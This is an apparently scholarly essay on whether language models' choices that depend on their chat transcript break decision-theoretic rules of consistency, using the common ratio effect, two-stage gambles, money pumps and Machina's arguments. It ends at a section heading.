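# The Transcript as Decision State: Are Language Models' History-Dependent Choices Inconsistent?

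## What is a transcript, and what would it be for a model to choose consistently over time?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run such a program repeatedly, adding one piece each time. People increasingly let them make decisions about money, such as what to buy, what price to accept and how much risk to take. The model's only input when it acts is its transcript, which contains the instructions, the user's messages, any tool results and the model's own earlier output, up to a maximum length. If the transcript includes a record of a lost bet, that record is part of the input to the next choice and may change it.

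Decision theorists have argued for decades about whether a rational agent may let the past affect its choices in this way. The usual view in economics is that only what still lies ahead should count, though some theorists disagree. Language models are a peculiar case for this argument because a model's past within a session is only text, which an experimenter can rewrite at will.

### From text to choice

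The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For a transcript x, the model computes a score u_i(x), called a logit, for every token i in the vocabulary. It does so with a very large set of numbers, its weights, which come out of training and stay the same while people use the model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write out the standard rule that turns these scores into probabilities:

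P(i | x, τ) = exp(u_i(x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j(x)/τ)

The symbol τ is the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Suppose the transcript ends with a request to answer A or B, and the logit for A is 2 higher than the logit for B. Ignoring other tokens, the model answers A about 88% of the time at temperature 1 and 73% of the time at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of A answers approaches 100%.

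So "the model's choice" can mean two things. It can mean the most likely answer, in which case the same transcript always gives the same choice. Or it can mean a random draw from the probabilities, and then a model may answer A in one run and B in the next from identical text without anything having changed. Under sampling, the quantity to compare between transcripts is the probability of A. Buchanan and Foster read it straight from the logits where the weights are public, and estimate it from repeated answers where they are not. To say that a model prefers A to B is shorthand for saying that A gets the higher probability. (Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. Each token of that reasoning joins the text from which the model computes the next one, so the final answer depends on it too.)

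The model's weights don't change during a session, so only the text carries information from one turn to the next. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its main programming interface as stateless, meaning that by default the developer resends the whole conversation with every request. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chat model therefore can't keep a secret word in mind while a player guesses its letters. When the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "car" and the player guesses T, a host holding "cat" must reveal the letter and a host holding "car" must not. But the transcript is the same in both cases, so the probability of each reply is too, and there is no fact about which word the model is holding.

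As with a secret word, a model's later choice cannot depend on a plan it made privately if the plan never reaches the later transcript. A plan made in hidden reasoning may or may not reach it. Baldelli and colleagues describe chat products that discard hidden reasoning between turns, whereas Anthropic notes that whether earlier reasoning stays in context depends on the model. Two models can therefore have the same visible conversation but different transcripts.

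Ordinarily, the query and each action and result accumulate in what Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, call the interaction state. They train models to write notes to an external memory and to delete old messages from the transcript. Such a model's transcript is no longer a complete record of its history, though it is still all the model has to go on when it chooses.

A record of past choices can strongly affect a model's later ones, even in a trivial task. In an experiment from *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models had to pick between two actions ten times in a row, following stated probabilities. Under a fifty-fifty instruction and with no record of its earlier picks, Google's Gemma 4 took one of the actions 74% of the time. With the record in view, it took that action 50% of the time, and each of its 48 sequences contained exactly five picks of each action.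 Those splits were too even for random sequences, but the record still helped the model follow the instruction, so dependence on the past is not in itself a fault.

### Lotteries, trees and expected utility

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A decision tree is a diagram of a decision problem that unfolds in steps. *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) follows the usual convention: squares mark points where the agent chooses, circles mark points where chance determines what happens next, and every path ends in a payoff.

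Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice among lotteries. It assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Utility need not rise in proportion to money, so the theory allows for risk aversion. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study that tests language models against the theory, lists its four axioms: the agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are not circular, have no sudden jumps, and satisfy independence. Nearly all the theory's difficulties come from independence, which holds that if an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B, it also prefers a mixture of A and some third lottery to a mixture of B and that third lottery in the same proportions. The part that the two mixtures share should not affect the choice.

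Many people prefer 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, although the gamble is worth 3,200 on average. When both probabilities are divided by four, the choice is between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and many people switch to the larger prize. This switch violates expected utility theory. If the utility of nothing is zero, preferring the sure sum means that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 shows that 0.25 × u(3,000) is greater than 0.20 × u(4,000), so the agent must also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000. Economists call the switch the common ratio effect. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, treat these numbers, which come from a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, as its canonical version.

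The effect is less universal than textbooks suggest. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reviewed 143 experimental designs and found the effect in 59.4%, no effect in 30.1% and the reverse in 10.5%. McGranaghan and colleagues asked 2,102 people for the prizes that would leave them indifferent, and found that the effect grows as the common ratio gets smaller and disappears at the largest ratios they tested.

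Some of it may also be noise. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) recounts that random error in choices can produce the pattern even in an agent who obeys expected utility. This matters for a model that samples its answers. Suppose its logits track expected utility exactly, with a gap of 2 in favour of the sure 3,000. It then takes the sure sum 88% of the time. In the scaled-down pair the gap shrinks to a quarter of that, 0.5, and the model takes the 25% chance of 3,000 only 62% of the time. If we ask each question once, the forbidden switch appears in about 33% of runs and the opposite switch in 7%, even though the model's preferences obey expected utility. This kind of noise moves the probability towards one half but never past it, so a change in which option a single model chooses more often is evidence of a violation, while a lopsided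 count of switches is not enough.

### The two-stage game and its three transcripts

The scaled-down pair can also come in two stages. In the first, there is a 75% chance that the game ends and pays nothing, and a 25% chance that the player reaches the second stage. There, the player chooses between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. Before the game starts, planning to take the sure sum gives a 25% chance of 3,000, and planning to gamble gives a 20% chance of 4,000. Someone who compares these overall chances may well plan to gamble, but may then take the certain 3,000 after reaching the second stage.

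Kahneman and Tversky's figures come close to this pattern. According to EconPort's *Prospect Theory*, a page in an online university handbook, 65% of people preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 in the one-stage version, while 78% took the sure 3,000 in the two-stage version. But people had to commit themselves before the first stage ran, so the figures show that they treated two descriptions of the same chances differently, not that they broke a plan.

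For a language model, the pieces of the game come apart into separate texts. Minimal versions could read as follows.

| Transcript | Wording |
|---|---|
| Planning | "A game has two stages. With a 75% chance it ends after stage one and pays nothing. With a 25% chance it goes on, and you choose between A, 3,000 for sure, and B, an 80% chance of 4,000. Stage one has not run yet. Which will you take if the game goes on?" |
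| Arrival | The same description of the game, then: "Stage one has now run, and the game goes on. Which do you take, A or B?" |
| Control | "Choose between A, 3,000 for sure, and B, an 80% chance of 4,000. Which do you take?" |

The arrival and control transcripts share a continuation problem (the options, chances and payoffs still ahead) and differ only in the recorded past. Such pairs are easy to build with Anthropic's interface, since it accepts earlier replies that the model never wrote. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another place on the menu can change how strongly a model favours it, even though position shouldn't matter, so a fair test swaps A and B. The experimenter also has to decide whether the arrival transcript includes the model's answer to the planning question, because a model that can see its plan may simply repeat it.

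Comparing arrival with control shows whether the recorded past changes the choice, and comparing planning with arrival shows whether the choice matches the plan. The two results constrain each other. Suppose a model picks the gamble 65% of the time in the planning transcript and 22% of the time in the control. The two differences must then add up to 43 percentage points. If the model gambles 22% of the time on arrival, the past has made no difference and the whole gap is a departure from the plan. If it gambles 65% of the time, it has kept to the plan and the whole gap is an effect of the past. A rate in between divides the gap between the two, but no rate can make both differences zero.

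In people, the gap seems to come mostly from planning ahead. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer ran the arrival and control versions with real money, offering £8 for sure or an 80% chance of £14. Some participants had only a 25% chance of reaching the choice, decided by picking squares on a screen, while others went straight to it. The researchers found no evidence that this history mattered. But Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, found that people violate "timing independence", the rule that choosing before or after chance has played its part should make no difference. Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, auctioned games of the same shape to 40 students. In one set, bids averaged £4.51 when players could choose after the draw and £2.42 when they had to commit beforehand, though the final chances on offer were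 the same. These bids show what people will pay, and someone could dislike committing early and still choose the same thing. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* provides direct evidence of broken plans for other gambles, drawing on brokerage records and experiments in which people planned to stop after losses and then chased them.

### Why inconsistency might cost something

The traditional reason to worry about inconsistent choices is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves it worse off whatever happens. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a university dean and three contracts. You hold A, a full professorship at $5,000. You prefer C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, to A because it pays a lot more. You prefer B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it has more prestige for slightly less money,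 and you prefer A to B for the same reason. The dean charges you $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and $20 more to swap B for A. You now have the contract you started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer you the same trades again.

If you know the dean's routine in advance, you can refuse to complete the cycle of trades, though Gustafsson builds other sequences to exploit agents who look ahead. It is also unclear how many models have such circular preferences. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, the models ranked investment options with almost no cycles. The two-stage game involves no cycle either. There, the agent's choice between the same two options changes, and it is much less obvious that a trader can make money from that.

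An important difference between the professor and a language model in the dean's office is that the model's input includes a transcript of its trades. After three trades, the model holds contract A again, but its input has changed because the transcript now contains three payments. A model that wanted C at the start may now turn it down, which raises the question of whether it has contradicted itself.

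Gustafsson's arguments rest on the principle that what it is rational to choose at some point in a tree depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. If the offers still ahead are the same, the arrival and control transcripts therefore pose the same problem, and a model that answers them differently is inconsistent, however natural its reasons may sound. The economist Mark Machina disagrees. He argues that an agent who has come through the 75% risk of getting nothing is partway through a lottery that it evaluated as a whole, so it has good reason to carry on as planned even where someone without that history would take the sure sum. This argument seems almost too easy to make for language models, because the two transcripts are different inputs and a different answer is then a response to a different state. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026)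 makes a similar move with the same 3,000 and 4,000. The usual human choices violate independence if an outcome is just a sum of money, but not if outcomes are described more richly. However, a fine enough description will excuse almost anything, including the professor's $60, since "A when I could have kept A for free" is not quite the same thing as A.

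## Which rules of consistent choice does dependence on the past break?

Gustafsson and Machina disagree about the rule that an agent's past must not change how it ranks its remaining options. The two-stage game also involves two other rules, and a choice that looks inconsistent may break any of the three.

### The rules in symbols

Let h be the agent's history, which consists of its own choices and the results of chance so far. The symbol ∅ stands for an empty history, as when someone offers the agent a choice with nothing before it. A continuation plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice it may still face. For two such plans c and d, c ≿_h d means that after history h the agent ranks c at least as high as d, and c ≻_h d means that it ranks c strictly higher.

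Nothing so far prevents an agent from having a completely different ranking after every history. The three rules restrict this.

Separability requires that if histories h and h′ leave the same continuation problem, then c ≿_h d exactly when c ≿_h′ d. The past may change which options the agent has left, but not how the agent ranks them.

Dynamic consistency connects the ranking after h with the ranking at the start. Suppose h has some chance of occurring, and two complete plans differ only in that, if h occurs, one continues with c and the other with d. At the start, the agent must rank the plan with c at least as high as the plan with d exactly when c ≿_h d.

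Reduction applies only at the start, when the agent compares complete plans. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two plans that give every payoff the same final probability, however many stages each has.

For a model that samples its answers, we can use choice probabilities instead of rankings. The forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* does this for separability, requiring that the lotteries on offer fully determine the agent's probability of taking each action. An agent that always picks at random meets this requirement, so separability alone is not evidence of good judgement.

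### How the rules force independence

Let A be 3,000 for sure, B the 80% chance of 4,000, and g the history in which the game has reached its second stage. Suppose the agent takes A when someone simply offers it the pair, so that A ≻_∅ B.

1. After g, the agent faces the same continuation problem as in the simple offer. By separability, A ≻_g B.
2. The history g has a 25% chance of coming about. By dynamic consistency, the agent must prefer, at the start, the plan "A if the game goes on" to the plan "B if the game goes on".
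3. The plan with A gives a 25% chance of 3,000. The plan with B gives a 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% chance of 4,000. By reduction, the agent must prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000 when both are ordinary one-stage lotteries.

The same argument works with any probability p in place of 25%, any lottery Q in place of the empty-handed ending, and any two lotteries in place of A and B. It leads from "A over B" to "A mixed with Q over B mixed with Q", which is independence. Expected utility satisfies all three rules. It values a complete plan at p times the expected utility of the continuation, plus a term for Q that is the same for both plans, so the ranking of plans always agrees with the ranking of continuations.

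The economist Peter Hammond gave the best-known general argument of this kind in 1988, and Edi Karni and David Schmeidler put it into more standard terms in 1991. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) states the result in their formalism. If an agent has complete, transitive preferences without sudden jumps and satisfies reduction and separability, then it satisfies dynamic consistency if and only if it satisfies independence. The argument does not need full reduction. *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* (Sarin and Wakker, 1994) derives independence from two ordinary practices in decision analysis, working backwards from the end of the tree and treating the order of two consecutive chance events as irrelevant.

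Many economists now use "consequentialism" to mean separability alone, but Hammond used it for a broader principle of his own. McClennen (1990) points out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* that Hammond's principle makes the structure of the decision tree irrelevant, so an agent who chooses step by step must reach the same outcome as if it had chosen a complete plan at the start.

An agent with the common ratio effect takes A in the simple offer but prefers the 20% chance of 4,000 in the scaled-down pair, so at least one of the three steps must fail. We can look for the failure by comparing choices across transcripts. Comparing the control and arrival transcripts tests separability, and comparing the arrival and planning transcripts tests dynamic consistency. To test reduction, we need to compare the planning transcript with a fourth transcript that offers the scaled-down pair as one-stage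 lotteries. Kahneman and Tversky's participants seem to have violated reduction, and the past played no part because they made all their choices in advance.

An agent cannot escape by ranking A and B differently, as shown by an example from the statistician Howard Raiffa that Lotito retells in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you win a prize Q. If you draw a white ball, you choose between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8.55 you announce what you will choose if the ball is white, at 9.00 you draw, and at 9.05 you choose.

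If Q is $1 million, most people would rather announce the safe option, since it makes the million certain. If Q is nothing, most would announce the gamble, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. This pair of preferences is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. But once you hold a white ball, you can no longer get Q, and the remaining choice is the same in both cases. If you ignore Q at 9.05, you'll take the same option in both cases, which breaks one of the two announcements.

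### Who gives up what

Hammond keeps the rules and gives up the preferences that violate independence. Anyone who wants to keep those preferences has to drop a rule, and a simple model of an agent shows what dropping each one involves. Suppose the agent values money in proportion to its amount but distorts probabilities, treating an 80% chance as worth 70% of the prize, a 25% chance as worth 29% and a 20% chance as worth 26%. When offered the original pair directly, it values A at 3,000 and the 80% chance of 4,000 at 2,800, so it takes A. When offered the scaled-down pair in one stage, it values the 25% chance of 3,000 at 870 and the 20% chance of 4,000 at 1,040, so it prefers the chance of 4,000.

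One version of this agent violates dynamic consistency. At the start it plans to gamble, because it values that plan at 1,040 and the plan to take the sure sum at 870. When it reaches the choice, it considers only what is still ahead, values the gamble at 2,800, and takes the sure 3,000 instead.

Another version drops reduction, an approach that Etchart-Vincent credits to the economist Uzi Segal. This agent works backwards, replacing each second-stage option with its value at that stage and then applying the first-stage weight. The plan with A is worth 29% of 3,000, or 870, and the plan with B is worth 29% of 2,800, or 812, so the agent plans to take A and then takes it. But it values the same 20% chance of 4,000 at 812 when the chance comes in two stages and at 1,040 when it comes in one. Etchart-Vincent notes that people often violate reduction, but that researchers have studied this solution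 less because it makes calculating with decision trees awkward.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, drops separability. His agent, on arriving at the second stage, doesn't compare A with B as if they had just come up. It puts the whole original lottery back into its preference function V, including the 75% risk that it has already come through:

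V(0, 0.75; 3,000, 0.25) against V(0, 0.75; 4,000, 0.20; 0, 0.05)

The values are again 870 and 1,040, so the agent gambles, as it planned. It would take the sure 3,000 if someone offered it the pair without the game.

### The mother and the coin

In Machina's most famous case, a mother has one treat, which she can't divide, and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. This violates independence, because if she is indifferent between the two outcomes, she should also be indifferent between either one and a lottery over them, whatever the odds.

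She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin now asks for another toss. He has a good argument, because his mother has just shown that she prefers tossing to giving Abigail the treat, and she has the same two options again. She tells him that he has had his chance. If she accepted his argument, she would have to toss again, and then again for whichever child lost, and nobody would ever get the treat.

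In Machina's terms, the mother still ranks complete lotteries as she did at the start. Giving Abigail the treat now completes the even lottery that she wanted. Tossing again if Abigail wins would give Benjamin a 75% chance overall, 50% from the first toss and 25% from the second. If the mother cares about an even chance, she should reject that plan both before and after the first toss. Her ranking of "toss" and "give it to Abigail" has changed with the history, but she hasn't changed her mind about the plan.

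The story is persuasive partly because it is about fairness, since a second person has a claim to the treat. The two-stage game involves no such person. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that debates about dynamic inconsistency have mostly concerned aversion to risk and to unknown probabilities, though similar considerations apply to preferences for fairness. One could also say that the mother regards a treat won by a fair toss and a treat simply handed over as different outcomes, but whether this is right depends largely on how finely one may describe outcomes. Her case therefore shows that some violations of separability are sensible, but it lends less support to an agent who passes up 3,000 because of a danger that is over.

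### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

The philosopher Edward McClennen reached much the same position as Machina by thinking about willpower. Lotito sets out one of McClennen's decision trees, in which the agent can refuse to enter the game. With our prizes, an agent who refuses gets a side lottery that pays 3,001 if the game would have gone on and 1 if it would have ended. In either case, this is one unit more than the agent would get by entering the game and taking the sure sum. At the start, our agent values the plan to gamble at 1,040, the side lottery at 871 and the plan to take the sure sum at 870.

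| Agent | At the start | If the game goes on | Final chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Enters, meaning to gamble | Takes the sure sum | 25% chance of 3,000 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the side lottery | No choice left to make | 25% chance of 3,001, otherwise 1 |
| Resolute | Enters, meaning to gamble | Gambles | 20% chance of 4,000 |

The naive agent, sometimes called myopic, doesn't foresee that it will change its mind. It ends up with one unit less than the side lottery would have given it, whatever the outcome, and a trader could exploit this. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would take the sure sum, so it rules out the plan to gamble and picks the best remaining option. The resolute agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start.

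Authors disagree about which rule the sophisticated agent breaks. Lotito, following McClennen, considers it dynamically consistent because it never departs from the plan it adopts. On this view it violates part of reduction instead, since it would choose the gamble if a single decision at the start settled the matter. Etchart-Vincent considers it dynamically inconsistent because the plan it adopts isn't the one it ranks highest. If we define dynamic consistency by rankings, as above, Etchart-Vincent is right. The agent ranks gambling above the sure sum at the start and below it on arrival, and foresight only keeps this conflict from showing in its behaviour.

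Machina's agent and the resolute agent make the same choices for different reasons. Machina's agent gambles because it ranks B above A after g. The resolute agent would take A if it considered the pair afresh, but it gambles because it earlier resolved to. According to McClennen, as reported by Etchart-Vincent, sticking to such a resolution is feasible when both the earlier and the later self can expect to benefit from it.

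The tree with the side lottery doesn't meet that condition, because the later self doesn't benefit. If the game goes on, the later self faces an 80% chance of 4,000, but it would prefer the sure 3,001 that a sophisticated policy would have given it. The condition holds if the only alternative is to pay someone to enforce the plan, because then both selves gain by saving the fee. McClennen's case for keeping a plan is therefore stronger when the alternative is paying for commitment than when it is choosing a safer route.

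### Keeping several rules at once

Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, looked for agents who depart from expected utility but still satisfy separability and dynamic consistency. They impose these rules only on the tree at hand. Hammond's programme is more demanding, and Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, still works with an unrestricted range of finite trees. Sarin and Wakker also add their own condition, sequential consistency, which says that an agent who uses a certain family of models to evaluate each stage must be able to use the same family to evaluate complete plans.

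Multiple priors is one family of models that can meet all these conditions. When nobody knows the probabilities, the agent considers a set of possible ones and values each plan at its lowest expected utility across that set. In Sarin and Wakker's example, a firm makes a production decision, learns whether its unit cost is high or low, and then makes a marketing decision without knowing the size of the market.

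An example with invented figures shows why this works. Suppose the chance of a high cost is between 40% and 60%, and the chance of a big market is between 30% and 50% whatever the cost. If the cost is high, a plan earns 100 in a big market and nothing in a small one. If the cost is low, it earns 200 in a big market and 100 in a small one. Working backwards, the firm uses the worst chance of a big market, 30%, and values the plan at 30 after a high cost and 130 after a low cost. It then uses the worst chance of a high cost, 60%, which gives 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 130 = 70. If the firm instead evaluates the whole plan at once and allows every combination of these chances, it gets 70 again, because the same chances give the lowest value. Sarin and Wakker prove that the two methods always agree when the overall set contains every such combination and the firm uses the same utility function throughout.

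This doesn't help much with the two-stage game. The agent knows the chances there, and the multiple priors model is just expected utility when there is only one probability distribution. Our probability-distorting agent belongs to the family of rank-dependent models, for which Sarin and Wakker find that the agent may depart from expected utility in at most one stage. Hill reaches a more permissive result in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* by redefining dynamic consistency. Hill argues that it should apply to the contingencies the agent envisages, which may differ from the events that actually resolve the uncertainty, and shows that this version is compatible with both separability and non-expected utility.

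When people have to give up one of the two rules, they seem to give up dynamic consistency more often than separability. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) had participants choose before and after a signal about the contents of an urn. Most of those who disliked unknown probabilities violated at least one rule, and they were more likely to keep separability than dynamic consistency. Machina's agent may be a defensible ideal, but it doesn't describe most of these people well.

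### Is it a mistake to count risks that are over?

To a critic, Machina has built the sunk cost fallacy into his agent's preferences. The agent resembles someone who sits through a terrible film because the ticket was expensive. The money is gone whether that person stays or leaves, so it shouldn't affect the decision. On this view, the 75% risk shouldn't affect the agent's choice either, because it has already passed once the game continues.

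He replies, in a passage Lotito quotes, that such a risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. For example, someone who has just eaten a pizza may not want another, and nobody calls that a fallacy. He adds that separability over time is a dynamic version of the property his agents reject when they violate independence, so insisting on it assumes the point at issue.

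I don't think the pizza analogy settles the question, because eating one pizza leaves you full and so changes what the next one will be like. A risk that came to nothing doesn't change the payoffs in this way. The analogy works only if the agent cares about having run the risk, and the dispute is over whether it may care about that.

Machina's agent is accused of honouring sunk costs, but it also differs from most people who do. The agent decides at the start how past risks will count, so if it would have planned to walk out of a bad film, it walks out. Someone who planned to leave but stays because of the ticket has broken a plan, and Machina's argument doesn't excuse that.

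Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, asks whether the usual instrumental argument for separability works. The argument is that agents who violate the rule do badly by their own standards. Thoma's example is Frieda, who has the Allais preferences and faces the version of the urn in which Q is nothing. At the start she would choose the gamble on $5 million, but when she gets a white ball she takes the safe $1 million.

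Whether Frieda has done badly depends on which of her preferences set the standard. If the standard is her preferences among the prospects still open to her, she has done well, because she took the one she prefers. If it is her preferences among the prospects she had at the start, she should have gambled, and her mistake was to look only ahead. Hammond's argument works only if she must both follow her current preferences and end up with the prospect that was best at the start. Thoma finds no single standard that supports both demands. A mixed standard doesn't help either, since it would require Frieda to compromise between her existing preferences, not to form new ones.

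A better argument against Frieda is that, if offered the chance, she would pay a small fee at the start to bind herself to the gamble. She would pay because she knows she would otherwise choose the safe option, and she would end up poorer in every case than if she had gambled without paying. Thoma accepts that something has gone wrong here. But we can criticise Frieda for it only if we judge her by outcomes alone. If a taste for certain kinds of prospect could itself be one of her ends, a strong enough preference for certainty could justify even a safe option that pays less whatever happens.

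If only outcomes count, though, many choices are permissible. Thoma imagines the Cookie Monster, who wants nothing but cookies, deciding whether to give up 40 cookies for a coin toss that might win him 100. Either choice seems reasonable. By the same standard, it is permissible for Frieda to gamble after drawing the white ball, even though she would prefer to play safe. If she does, she has no need to pay the fee, so she avoids the sure loss and keeps her Allais preferences.

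Teddy Seidenfeld objects that this course isn't available to Frieda, because she knows that she won't gamble when the time comes. Thoma answers that it is unavailable only because Frieda always follows her current preference among prospects, a policy that needs a defence. An expected utility theorist could still deny that outcomes leave so much room for different attitudes to risk. Without further argument for that denial, separability is a good way to avoid these problems, but not the only one.

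### What follows for an agent that reads its past

If an agent ranks the same continuations differently after two histories, it violates separability by definition. Whether it also violates dynamic consistency depends on how it ranked the complete plans at the start. All four combinations of satisfying or violating the two rules occur.

An expected utility maximiser who plans to take the sure 3,000, and takes it both on reaching the second stage and in the simple offer, keeps both rules. The naive agent keeps separability but breaks dynamic consistency, because it treats the second stage like a fresh offer and abandons its plan. The mother keeps dynamic consistency but breaks separability, because she follows her plan to refuse a toss that she would have welcomed an hour earlier.

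Lotito recounts Hammond's story of the potential addict, who breaks both rules. At the start, this person would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to take it, and likes addiction least. After starting, they prefer to carry on. Their history of taking the drug has reversed their ranking of stopping and carrying on, and undone their plan to stop.

*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* found that more people accept a risk when they can commit themselves to their initial strategy. The participants who planned to stop after losses and then chased them may be like the addict. They were dynamically inconsistent because they broke their plan. To find out whether the loss also changed how they ranked the next bet, one would have to offer the same people that bet without the loss.

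## Does the inconsistency disappear if the whole transcript is the state?

When people plan to stop betting after a loss and then bet again, the natural explanation is that the loss changed what they wanted. When a language model does the same, a simpler explanation is that it applies one fixed rule for turning transcripts into choices, and the loss changed only the transcript.

Researchers who train language models routinely treat the whole transcript as the state. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which an agent takes an action and moves to a new state, and the chances of each new state depend only on the current state and the action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define the state as all the tokens so far and the action as the next token, which is added to the end to form the new state. *Baselines and Score Centering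 in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the same definition. The definition also covers tasks that must end by a certain step. The best choice in such tasks usually depends on how many steps are left, and *ShiQ* (2025) points out that the state already contains the time step.

If the whole transcript is the state, the model's choice depends only on its current state. The same is true of anything whose state is defined to include its entire history. A gambler who doubles his stake after three straight losses responds only to his current state, provided that state includes his last three bets. So we learn nothing specific to language models by describing their choices this way, though the description is easier to take seriously for them because the state is a text we can read.

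Whether treating the whole transcript as the state makes a model's choices consistent depends on what we assume its preferences are about. They may be only about payoffs, but vary with the transcript. This reading, "transcript as state", is roughly Machina's position. Or they may be about the transcript itself, including the parts already written. Under this second reading, "transcript as outcome", any choices count as consistent.

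### Transcript as state

Separability requires the same ranking after any two histories that leave the same continuation problem. If the whole transcript is the state, two situations count as the same only if their transcripts also match. When text is only added, different pasts never produce the same transcript, so the rule no longer constrains choices across different histories. Every model satisfies this weaker rule because the same input always gives the same probabilities. A model that answers differently in the arrival and control transcripts still violates the original rule.

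Dynamic consistency, by contrast, is a rule about two different states. It governs how the ranking of plans at one transcript must fit with the ranking at a longer transcript that may follow, so a difference between the transcripts does not excuse a violation.

Three hypothetical models play the two-stage game. Each gambles 65% of the time in the planning transcript and 22% in the control.

| Gambles on arrival | Rules broken originally | Rules broken with transcript as state |
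|---|---|---|
| 65% | Separability | None |
| 40% | Separability and dynamic consistency | Dynamic consistency |
| 22% | Dynamic consistency | Dynamic consistency |

The model in the top row behaves like Machina's agent, and the redescription completely removes its inconsistency. The redescription also blocks the proof of independence at the first step, since we can no longer infer the ranking on arrival from a preference for the sure 3,000 in the control. It doesn't help the model in the bottom row, because that model's only fault was to abandon its plan.

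Taken literally, though, the redescription excuses more than violations of separability. Reduction compares two plans at a single transcript, but an experimenter who describes the plans in separate conversations has created two transcripts. A model with circular preferences, which prefers A to B in one fresh conversation, B to C in another and C to A in a third, hasn't contradicted itself either, because it expressed each preference at a different transcript. Even asking for a plan changes the transcript. To test any rule, we therefore have to decide which differences in wording to treat as having no effect on a model's preferences.

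### Transcript as outcome

If the agent values whole transcripts, a short proof shows that every model is consistent, including the one in the bottom row.

Suppose a session contains T choices, and let π(x) be the action that the model takes at transcript x. For now, assume that it always takes the same action at the same transcript. A complete transcript z records all T actions and the text that came before each one. Give it one point for each action that matches the model's rule:

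U(z) = the number of choices in z where the recorded action is π(the text before it)

At every transcript, following π from then on gives a higher expected U than doing anything else:

1. Take a transcript x at which n choices remain. The choices already made have earned some number of points, m, which nothing can change now.
2. Each remaining choice earns at most one point, so the final score can't be higher than m + n.
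3. An agent that follows π from x earns a point at every remaining choice, whatever chance, the user or the tools add to the text. Its expected score is therefore exactly m + n.
4. An agent that does anything else departs from π at some later point, or at x itself, with a probability p greater than zero. Its expected score is at most m + n − p.

The argument also holds at transcripts the model would never produce itself, so π is the unique best policy at every transcript. Since the agent maximises expected utility over complete transcripts, it satisfies independence, reduction and dynamic consistency with respect to them. It also satisfies separability, which rules out no choices in this setting.

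The proof works only if every session has the same number of choices. Otherwise, an agent could depart from π once to prolong the session and collect more points later. We can fix this by deducting a point for each mismatch and awarding nothing for a match, so following π scores zero and anything else scores less than zero on average. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses a reward of this kind to show that any policy can be made optimal.

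This utility function has a strange implication for the model that plans to gamble and then takes the sure sum. If the game goes on, a transcript in which the model announces a gamble and then takes the 3,000 scores two points, while one in which it announces a gamble and then gambles scores only one. So even at the start, the model prefers to say it will gamble and then take the sure sum. Its announcement is just another action that earns a point and no longer expresses a preference about the later choice.

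The professor who pays the dean $60 to end up with the same contract also does well by this scoring. If the professor's rule is to accept each swap, accepting all three scores three points, and refusing any of them scores less. The professor has lost $60 but prefers the transcript with three payments to any other. A money pump is supposed to leave an agent worse off by its own standards, and an agent that follows its own rule can never be worse off by these standards.

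The construction also predicts nothing. To write down U, we must already know what the model would do, π(x), at every transcript x. The hypothesis that the model maximises some utility over transcripts allows any action at a transcript where we haven't yet seen it act. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) make the related complaint that pursuing a goal researchers define by behaviour may amount to no more than carrying out the policy that defines it.

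### Shah's argument about goals

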